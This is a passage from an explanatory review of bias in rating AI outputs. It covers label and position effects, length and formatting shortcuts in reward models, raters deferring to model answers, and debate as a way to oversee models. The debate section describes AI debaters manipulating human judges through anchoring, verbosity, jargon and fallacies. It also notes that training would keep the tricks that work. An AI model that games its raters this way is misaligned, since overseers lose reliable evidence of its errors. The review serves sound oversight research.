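| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's preferences by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' by 34.3. Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's version, and correct labels removed that preference. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) reports a similar shift in a more ordinary task. When people compared two rephrasings of a text, they chose the AI's version 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% of the time when it was labeled "Human Generated".

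The bias can also favour AI. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), a chemistry model slightly outscored human experts when evaluators knew who wrote each answer. In a separate blind test, the scores converged, and the evaluators preferred the model only 43% of the time.

### Why AI judges seem to disagree

The evidence on whether labels sway AI judges looks contradictory. Nahar and colleagues gave their comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference between any two labels in the models' ratings of logic. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles and then voted for the best. Changing the names on the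 posts shifted the votes by up to 50 percentage points. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels, 11% when they carried its own name and 51% when they carried Claude's.

Both studies used the same version of Gemini, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The studies differed in at least three ways. First, a careful judge can find a fallacy in the text, whereas "best blog post" has no right answer. Second, Nahar and colleagues' models scored one comment at a time, while Saraf and colleagues' models had to pick one post out of three. A small nudge can reverse a choice between two almost equally good posts but barely move a score. Saraf and colleagues' data support this, since the same false names changed scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by 12 points at most. Third, Saraf and colleagues' labels named rival products, including the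 judge itself, instead of just "human" or "AI". With only ten titles, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the swings are large.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the question put to the judges matters even when the format stays the same. Their eight AI judges also scored one answer at a time, and two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also used in Nahar and colleagues' study. All eight gave higher trust scores to answers labelled as human, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Unlike the validity of an argument, trust in health advice depends partly on who gives it.

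Political questions can produce even larger effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 AI judgments of short statements. When no source was given, the models agreed with almost every statement, usually at above 90%. But DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when told the author was "a person" and at 0% when told the author was "a person from China".

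The developer needs raters' opinions of an answer to be independent of who wrote it. The source is sometimes good evidence, since a doctor's answer to a health question is more likely to be right than a stranger's, but the developer already knows who wrote each answer and can take the author's record into account later.

### Running an anonymous comparison

Khan (2026) describes a typical procedure in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The judges in that paper are AI models, but the steps would be the same for people.

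1. Each model answers the same prompt, so no model gains from having had an easier question.
2. The organiser removes names and other identifying marks and calls the answers "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and so on. This takes away the author's reputation.
3. The organiser shuffles the answers separately for each judge, so no model gains from always coming first.
4. Each judge ranks the answers without seeing anyone else's ranking, which keeps one judge's opinion from influencing another's.
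5. Once all the rankings are in, the organiser matches the answers to the models, using a list that the judges could not see.

The organiser acts as a forensic case manager, though software can do most of the work. Chatbot Arena uses a version of this arrangement with the public. According to Contrary Research, which an investment firm publishes, visitors see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and learn the models' names only after voting. The site ignores any votes cast after the names appear.

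Shuffling the answers spreads the benefit of coming first evenly, but raters still favour the first answer. Suppose a rater picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A model that always came first would win 60% of these contests, while one that came first half the time would win 50%. Shuffling turns the bias into noise, which averages out over many comparisons. In 80 comparisons, though, a random shuffle typically puts one side first 44 or 45 times instead of 40. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) avoids this imbalance by placing each version first in exactly 40 of each model's 80 pairs.

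A stricter method is to show every pair twice, once in each order. In *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026), an AI judge compared answers this way, and an answer won only if the judge chose it both times. Any other result counted as a tie, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have produced only ties. This method doubles the work. A human rater might also remember the first verdict, so it would be better to give the two orders to different people.

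Recent studies disagree about how much the order of the answers still affects AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a negligible effect in five models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers four languages and includes some small models, judges gave the same verdict in both orders only 62 to 70% of the time, depending on what they were judging. They favoured the first answer in every language. Randomising the order takes almost no effort, so developers have no reason to wait until the disagreement is resolved.

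### What the text gives away

An answer keeps its author's style when the name is removed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four developers answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order random. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at almost three positions.

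The models also ranked the answers to 200 of these questions with the names showing, as a test of blinding. The average bias was 1.15 positions with names and 1.24 without, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias and may have slightly increased it. The models were presumably responding to something in the text, such as familiar phrasing or a shared idea of what a good answer contains. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether a model's opinion of its own work or the other judges' opinion is more accurate.

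People may be worse at recognising an author. In the 2024 study *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, they could not tell which of two unlabelled texts a human had written, though someone who uses a chatbot every day may by now recognise its style. But a text can still mislead a rater who doesn't know who wrote it, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Length and formatting are part of what has to be judged, like the words of a handwritten note about a crime. Sometimes they are real merits. A numbered list suits a recipe, and a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one.

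Length seems to have the strongest effect on human voters. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang analysed Chatbot Arena votes and found that length mattered much more than headings, bold type or lists. AI judges also tend to give longer answers better marks. In Ansari and colleagues' data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher on average. Neither result shows how much of the advantage the longer answers deserved.

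Researchers can test the effect of formatting more cleanly, because they can change it without changing the words. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges chose the version with headings and other formatting between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators who saw 30 of the same pairs chose it 57% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference in so small a sample. A developer who replaced human raters with AI judges could therefore make this bias worse.

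Such features also give a reward model a shortcut. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines training pairs in which the preferred answer comes from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller one. In one set, the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs, so a reward model could do well by favouring the longer answer. For some pairs of models, a simple statistical classifier could tell the answers apart from formatting alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that favour long answers and bullet points even where these add nothing.

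### Adjusting for length and style

A developer can standardise the answers before anyone rates them. Khan asked for short answers in plain text, and Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o match the length and format of the experts' answers. This removes length and format as cues to who wrote an answer, but raters judge something different from what users will see. Khan also notes that requiring short, plain-text answers may suit some models better than others.

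Telling raters to ignore who wrote an answer is easier than hiding it, but it may not work. The AI judges in *Before Bringing It Up* were told to disregard length and position, but the study doesn't report whether they did. Most of the fingerprint examiners who were told to ignore the Madrid story failed to do so.

The third approach is to leave the answers alone and correct the results. Li and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena in 2024 by adding style to the choice formula from the first section. In simplified form, with length as the only style feature,

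P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γz), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, and γ measures how much voters reward length. Because the length difference is divided by the total length, 20 extra words count for a lot beside a 20-word answer and very little beside a 500-word one. Suppose two models are equally strong, A's answers are twice as long as B's, and γ is 1. Then z is 1/3 and A wins 58% of the votes. A would be rated stronger under the ordinary formula, but under the adjusted one the eight points above 50% are explained by length. Fitting the adjusted formula to all the votes at once gives estimates of γ and every model's strength.

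After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish padding from substance. If a model writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, and voters like the explanation, the formula may attribute some of that preference to length and lower the model's score for being helpful. They propose randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of substance. The method also corrects the scores of whole models, not individual votes, so a developer who trains on the votes has to build a similar correction into the reward model.

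These corrections can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the models instead preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. In a controlled test, adjusting the models' internal representations reduced this bias without making them less accurate. *BiasReducer* (2026) provides a test for the more familiar bias toward long answers. It uses real Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that simply favors longer answers will get these wrong.

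A correction covers only the features that somebody has thought to measure. Chatbot Arena later added a control for sentiment because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues write in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* doesn't show that the models changed in response to the votes. But training on approval would probably make models more expressive, since warmth can still raise a model's score after length is controlled for.

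## Raters who see the model's answer before they check it

Even when the author's name is hidden, the model's answer can bias the rater checking it. A rater who has just read a confident argument that Linda is a feminist bank teller starts checking with that conclusion in mind. The rater has to see the answer to judge it, but the developer can delay showing it, as a laboratory delays showing an examiner the suspect's fingerprint. The rater would first answer the question alone, record that answer, and then read the model's.

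Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments that followed this order. Both used models from 2023, which were far weaker than today's. People questioned GPT-3.5 in the first experiment, and the second used GPT-4. An introductory passage in the 2025 version names GPT-4 for the first experiment, but the method description and the peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), both give GPT-3.5.

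### Committing first and deferring anyway

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

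Participants first gave their own answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, and gave a final answer. They couldn't search the internet, but a tutorial had taught them ways to expose the model's mistakes, such as restarting the conversation and asking the same question again.

Their first answers were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%, below the 75% the model scored alone. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%, but they moved further towards it when it was right. The average shift would take someone from 50% to 82% when the model was right and from 50% to 69% when it was wrong.

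Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong. Of these participants, 72 still reached the right answer and 120 (62.5%) accepted the mistake. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, participants must have accepted about 82% of the model's right answers. These acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a lenient criterion of about −0.6.

The 72 successes overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer by the time the participant asked. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a broken rule or conversations that produced nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from what the model told them. Participants therefore exposed about one in five of the model's mistakes by questioning it, and Recchia and colleagues warn that questioning would work less well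 on a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

This result weakens the case for applying sequential unmasking to raters. Every participant committed to an answer before any contact with the model, and most still deferred to it. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the first answer, so committing may have reduced deference a little, but not enough. Participants were also free to change their answers completely, which linear sequential unmasking would not allow. A developer could limit revisions in the same way, or use only the first answers, but those were right just 55% of the time, so there is little value in protecting them.

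### What a first answer is worth

If a rater records an answer before seeing the model's, the developer gets an opinion that the model hasn't influenced. How much the developer can learn from it depends on how often the rater is right. The table shows what a developer could infer if the model is right 75% of the time and the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

| Rater's accuracy alone | Chance the model is right if the rater agrees | Chance the model is right if the rater disagrees |
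|---|---|---|
| 55% | 79% | 71% |
| 70% | 88% | 56% |
| 80% | 92% | 43% |
| 90% | 96% | 25% |

When raters are right 55% of the time, a disagreement lowers the chance that the model is right only from 75% to 71%. A disagreement means the model is probably wrong only if the rater is more accurate than the model.

The participants' deference was also fairly sensible. Someone who is right 55% of the time and has an adviser who is right 75% of the time should usually take the advice, and the participants would have scored higher if they had always done so. But a rater who always agrees with the model accepts every mistake it makes, so the developer learns nothing from the ratings.

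A rater's own first answer might still protect them by giving them something to defend, but that seems to depend on how confident they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave answers that conflicted with an AI's in 206 trials. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 40% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer.

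People can be confident and wrong, though. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, yet they took too little of its advice. Most people probably feel able to judge a hotel review, whereas almost nobody feels able to judge Lojban grammar. In the Linda puzzle, most people are confident in the wrong first answer, so committing to it could make them reject a model that explains the right one.

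Reading some evidence first may protect people from an AI's influence better than making a guess first. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they read the summary before the reviews. People who had already read users' reviews often didn't revise their opinion after seeing the summary. There is no correct opinion of a product, so this shows that people resisted influence, but not that they judged better.

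### Why an earlier experiment looked better

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. They thought the participants' questioning strategies had contributed, which encouraged the hope that people could use ordinary conversation to supervise a model that knew more than they did.

Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern more clearly, with an average of 3.6 messages before correct answers and 5.8 before wrong ones.

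They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects a mistake. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, which gives a score of about 48%. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers on everything they don't know, the pair scores 72% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60). The pair has no advantage over the model if the model also knows everything the person knows.

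The correlation doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. On a reading test, where participants had five minutes with a long story and so rarely knew the answer in advance, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. But the reanalysis shows that a good joint score is weak evidence of good supervision.

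### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants in the first experiment also read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each option, after giving their first answer and before questioning the model. They were told that at least one of the arguments had to be flawed. Considering the opposite view is an established remedy for confirmation bias.

These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no prepared arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they moved less towards the model's answer and were clearly more accurate when it was wrong. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, a four-point gain overall would mean a gain of about 16 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it. Still, it is the most encouraging result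 in either experiment, and most of it doesn't show in the overall score.

Calibration, however, was worse among people who read both arguments. Recchia and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. People who read both arguments scored 0.376, and those who read neither scored 0.329. This is probably because those who read neither were more confident in the model, which was right three times out of four. Their confidence improved their average score on the questions the model got right by more than it worsened it on the others. A developer who chose the procedure with the better average calibration would have picked the one that let more mistakes through.

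*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a related approach called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possibility without having to recommend one. Offering several possibilities may not be enough. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI advice, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 9 points. Debate extends a pair of prepared arguments by letting each side answer the other over several turns.

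### Research that strengthened the wrong belief

People in the first experiment could check the model only against itself. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers and paid them $17.50 a question. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same topics as before, though the Lojban ones were now about translation. GPT-4 got 36 of the 48 right.

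For each question, participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them scored 73% and the others 74%, about the same as GPT-4's 75%. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The suggestions lowered people's confidence in right answers but not in wrong ones.

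More worryingly, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in a later wave, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Many participants treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

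Raters can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search finds no contradiction. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 40% of its wrong answers and never contradicts a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 83%. But confidence in the exposed answers drops to zero, so average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

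Confirmation bias could explain this, but so could the material online, since the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which an ordinary web search is misleading. Separating the two explanations would require a large group of people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

Recchia and colleagues did recruit ten such people, outside the randomised experiment, and they scored 73%. Seeing GPT-4's answer therefore gave no visible advantage over a web search. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answer, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of the 106 were much closer together. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this narrower spread is what one would expect if the 106 were mostly following the same source. If so, their mistakes were correlated, and hiring more raters would add little.

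Collecting the researchers' answers separately from GPT-4's would have been more informative. If researchers working alone are right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, then the answers on which they agree are right 89% of the time. The developer would also know to recheck the answers on which they disagree. When one person saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, the developer got only a single opinion, which was right about 74% of the time.

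### Experts who judge before or after the AI

Doctors have had to decide when to look at an AI's results for longer than raters have. Radiologists call an AI a concurrent reader if they see its results while reading a scan, and a second reader if they see them afterwards.

Wrong advice can make raters much less accurate if they see it while judging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

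Experience protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal from 63% to 23%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. The study had only nine participants. Doctors can also be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader reached the right decision after a mistaken first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% vs. 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

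Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. After seeing the AI's verdicts, the second group revised only 70 of its 10,560 judgments, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

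The table compares these radiologists with the people who questioned GPT-3.5. The radiologists' figures cover the findings on which experts were expected to agree most, where the right answer is most certain.

| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople who answered first, then questioned GPT-3.5 | about 82% | 62.5% | about 0.6 | about −0.6 |
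| Radiologists who saw the AI's verdicts at once | 96% | 38% | about 2.1 | about −0.7 |
| Radiologists who judged first | 94% | 34% | about 2.0 | about −0.6 |

Judging first made the radiologists slightly more likely to reject the AI's advice, but no better at telling whether it was right. They accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct advice, so overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (90% and 91%). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about laypeople predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. Deciding first could improve how they relied on the AI, but did not necessarily help them see when its prediction was better than their own. In the table, the difference between experts and laypeople is much larger than the effect of any change of order.

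In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated a percentage from a tissue sample on their own, then saw an AI's estimate and on average moved about halfway towards it. They moved further under time pressure. People can move partway towards a percentage but not towards a yes-or-no finding, which may explain why the radiologists moved so little. Raters who score answers on a scale could be swayed in the same way as the pathologists.

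### When following the AI is the better choice

In medicine, seeing the AI's answer first can even help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they consulted it after writing their own answers and 85% if they consulted it first. The last two figures do not differ significantly, but those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone scored about 87%, so doctors who followed it more closely would tend to do well.

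A hospital wants the right diagnosis, whether it comes from the doctor or the machine, but a developer collects ratings to find the model's errors, and anchoring on the model's answer hides them. Thompson's argument about courts also applies here, because a rating is supposed to be independent evidence.

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that preserves this independence. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. In simulations using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, this procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

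However, when the AI was wrong, the separate procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than showing people the AI's advice. People who saw advice that contradicted their own judgment adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the separate procedure sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, was about 0.4 for people who saw the advice and 0.5 for the second person. Most of the separate procedure's gain therefore came from siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

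The second person often gave the same wrong answer as the AI without having seen it, presumably because some cases mislead both people and AI models. The table of first answers is too optimistic for such cases because it is based on the assumption that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

### What the delay costs

Asking raters for their own answer before they see the AI's adds little time. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between radiologists who judged first, who averaged 189 seconds per X-ray, and the others, who averaged 191. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors averaged 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be chance. When six doctors who had not followed the instructions were excluded, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. *Implementation of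 artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that in several studies radiologists were faster, and performed only minimally worse, when they used the AI as a concurrent reader, seeing its output while they read the image. Berger and colleagues' procedure takes more labor, because it needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

People may also dislike the extra effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people, some of whom used one of three designs meant to make them think before accepting an AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's reasoning, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A developer who chose a rating interface based on raters' preferences could easily discard the most protective one.

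Unlike a fingerprint, a model's answer can change after the person judging it records a first opinion. In Everett and colleagues' experiment, doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's response pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4's instructions required it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Even so, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in its list in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A rater who types a first answer into the chat may get the same answer back with better arguments, so the interface has to store the first answer where the model cannot read it.

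## Debates before a human judge

Raters who read a single AI's answer often miss its mistakes, and debate gives them an opposing AI to point those mistakes out. The Linda puzzle asks whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. One debater would describe how well feminist activism fits Linda's past, and the other would reply that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The judge only has to recognise that this reply is right, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

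Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) restates the method's central assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model trained to win debates should learn to avoid claims that its opponent can refute. On this view, the judge needs no protection from persuasion, because an equally skilled opponent answers every persuasive falsehood.

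Proponents also expect debate to narrow the question the judge must decide. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debaters focusing on flaws in each other's arguments until a person can judge what is left. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

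### Experiments with hidden stories

In the first human experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading questions, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and got better results. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, with the quotations marked as genuine by the software. Each round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop, with a small penalty for each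 extra round.

Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence to the judge. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which more skilful debaters should do less often.

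When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for a difference to appear. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same kind of hidden story with a later version of GPT-4, and its human judges benefited substantially from debate, according to Carro and colleagues.

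The comparison with consultancy may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a consultant who has to defend an answer it would not endorse is an artificially weak baseline, and prefers open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer. If that AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be right more often than the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates, but will catch none of its mistakes. A fair test of oversight therefore has to report results separately for the questions that the AI gets wrong.

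The debaters in these experiments helped judges who lacked the evidence by supplying it in quotations that the judges knew to be genuine. A rater who can see all the evidence but finds one side's wording more impressive has a different problem.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the story experiments began with almost no opinion because they had not read the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) instead recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Overall, judges were 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Accuracy improved by 15.2% among people with mainstream views but by only 4.7% among the sceptics, who had more to correct. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, since hearing both sides gives every judge an argument that supports their existing view.

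Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

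The rise of 16 points exaggerates what debate achieved. Of the 92 people, 38 (41.3%) answered correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterward, and this group happened to start well below the consultancy group. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Guessing would produce a final score at least 7.6 points from 50%, in either direction, about one time in six.

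The evidence for debate is stronger in a larger pool that adds participants who read similar debates before a group discussion. After reading, 61.3% of the combined group of more than 200 were right, which guessing is unlikely to explain. Participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, but when Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time.

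Debate was less reliable for AI judges than for human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a procedure that helps human judges will also work for an AI that replaces them.

### Detective debates with one side manipulated

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether an opponent protects the judge from persuasive tricks. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, but many readers suspect Colonel Barrow, who has large coat pockets.

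For each story, one AI accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. Each side spoke three times, first to set out facts, then to make its accusation, and then to reply to the other side. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to exploit one of four weaknesses.

- *Anchoring* is the pull of whatever a person hears first. The debater built its later arguments around the facts in its own opening.
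- *Verbosity* exploits the tendency to take length for quality. The debater spoke at greater length and added an extra supporting reason.
- *Jargon* makes an argument sound expert. The debater used legal or forensic terms that added nothing.
- *Fallacies* are errors of reasoning. The debater used one of seven, such as judging a person's character from a single outburst.

The manipulation helped the true side in half of the manipulated debates and the false side in the other half, and each version had two variants. With one unmanipulated debate per story, this made 68 debates (4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2)). Each participant read one debate, without the story, and chose a suspect. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct choice. Of 400 people, 369 remained after Liu and colleagues removed those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast.

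They estimated the effect with a version of the choice formula:

P(judge chooses first speaker) = σ(α + βX)

X is 1 if the first speaker used the manipulation, −1 if the second speaker did and 0 if neither did. α reflects how often people choose the first speaker when neither uses the manipulation, and β measures how much the manipulation shifts their choices towards the speaker who used it. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, which amount to an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards that speaker (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

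| Who used the manipulation | Judges | Chose the first speaker | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The formula's 8.6 points are half of the gap between 66.9% and 49.7%, but the effect was uneven. Compared with the unmanipulated debates, the tricks did not help the first speaker, while they gained the second speaker 21 points. The unmanipulated group is small, so its 70.8% may be too high by chance. Another possible reason is that a speaker who is already winning has less to gain from tricks.

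With a shift of 8.6 points, the manipulated side would win 58.6% of the time if the two sides were otherwise equally convincing. Training against a reward model fitted to such verdicts, with the illustrative penalty of 0.1 from the first section, would multiply the odds of the manipulated style by about 30.

### How far the result reaches

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained an additional reason, which may have persuaded some of the judges.

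Liu and colleagues also selected which manipulated debates to use. Six AI models judged each one, and they kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated another. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks that had already worked on at least one AI model, and an average attempt would probably achieve less. This makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary debates. It is still relevant to debates between models trained to win them, because training would also keep the tricks that work, and would select them from far more attempts.

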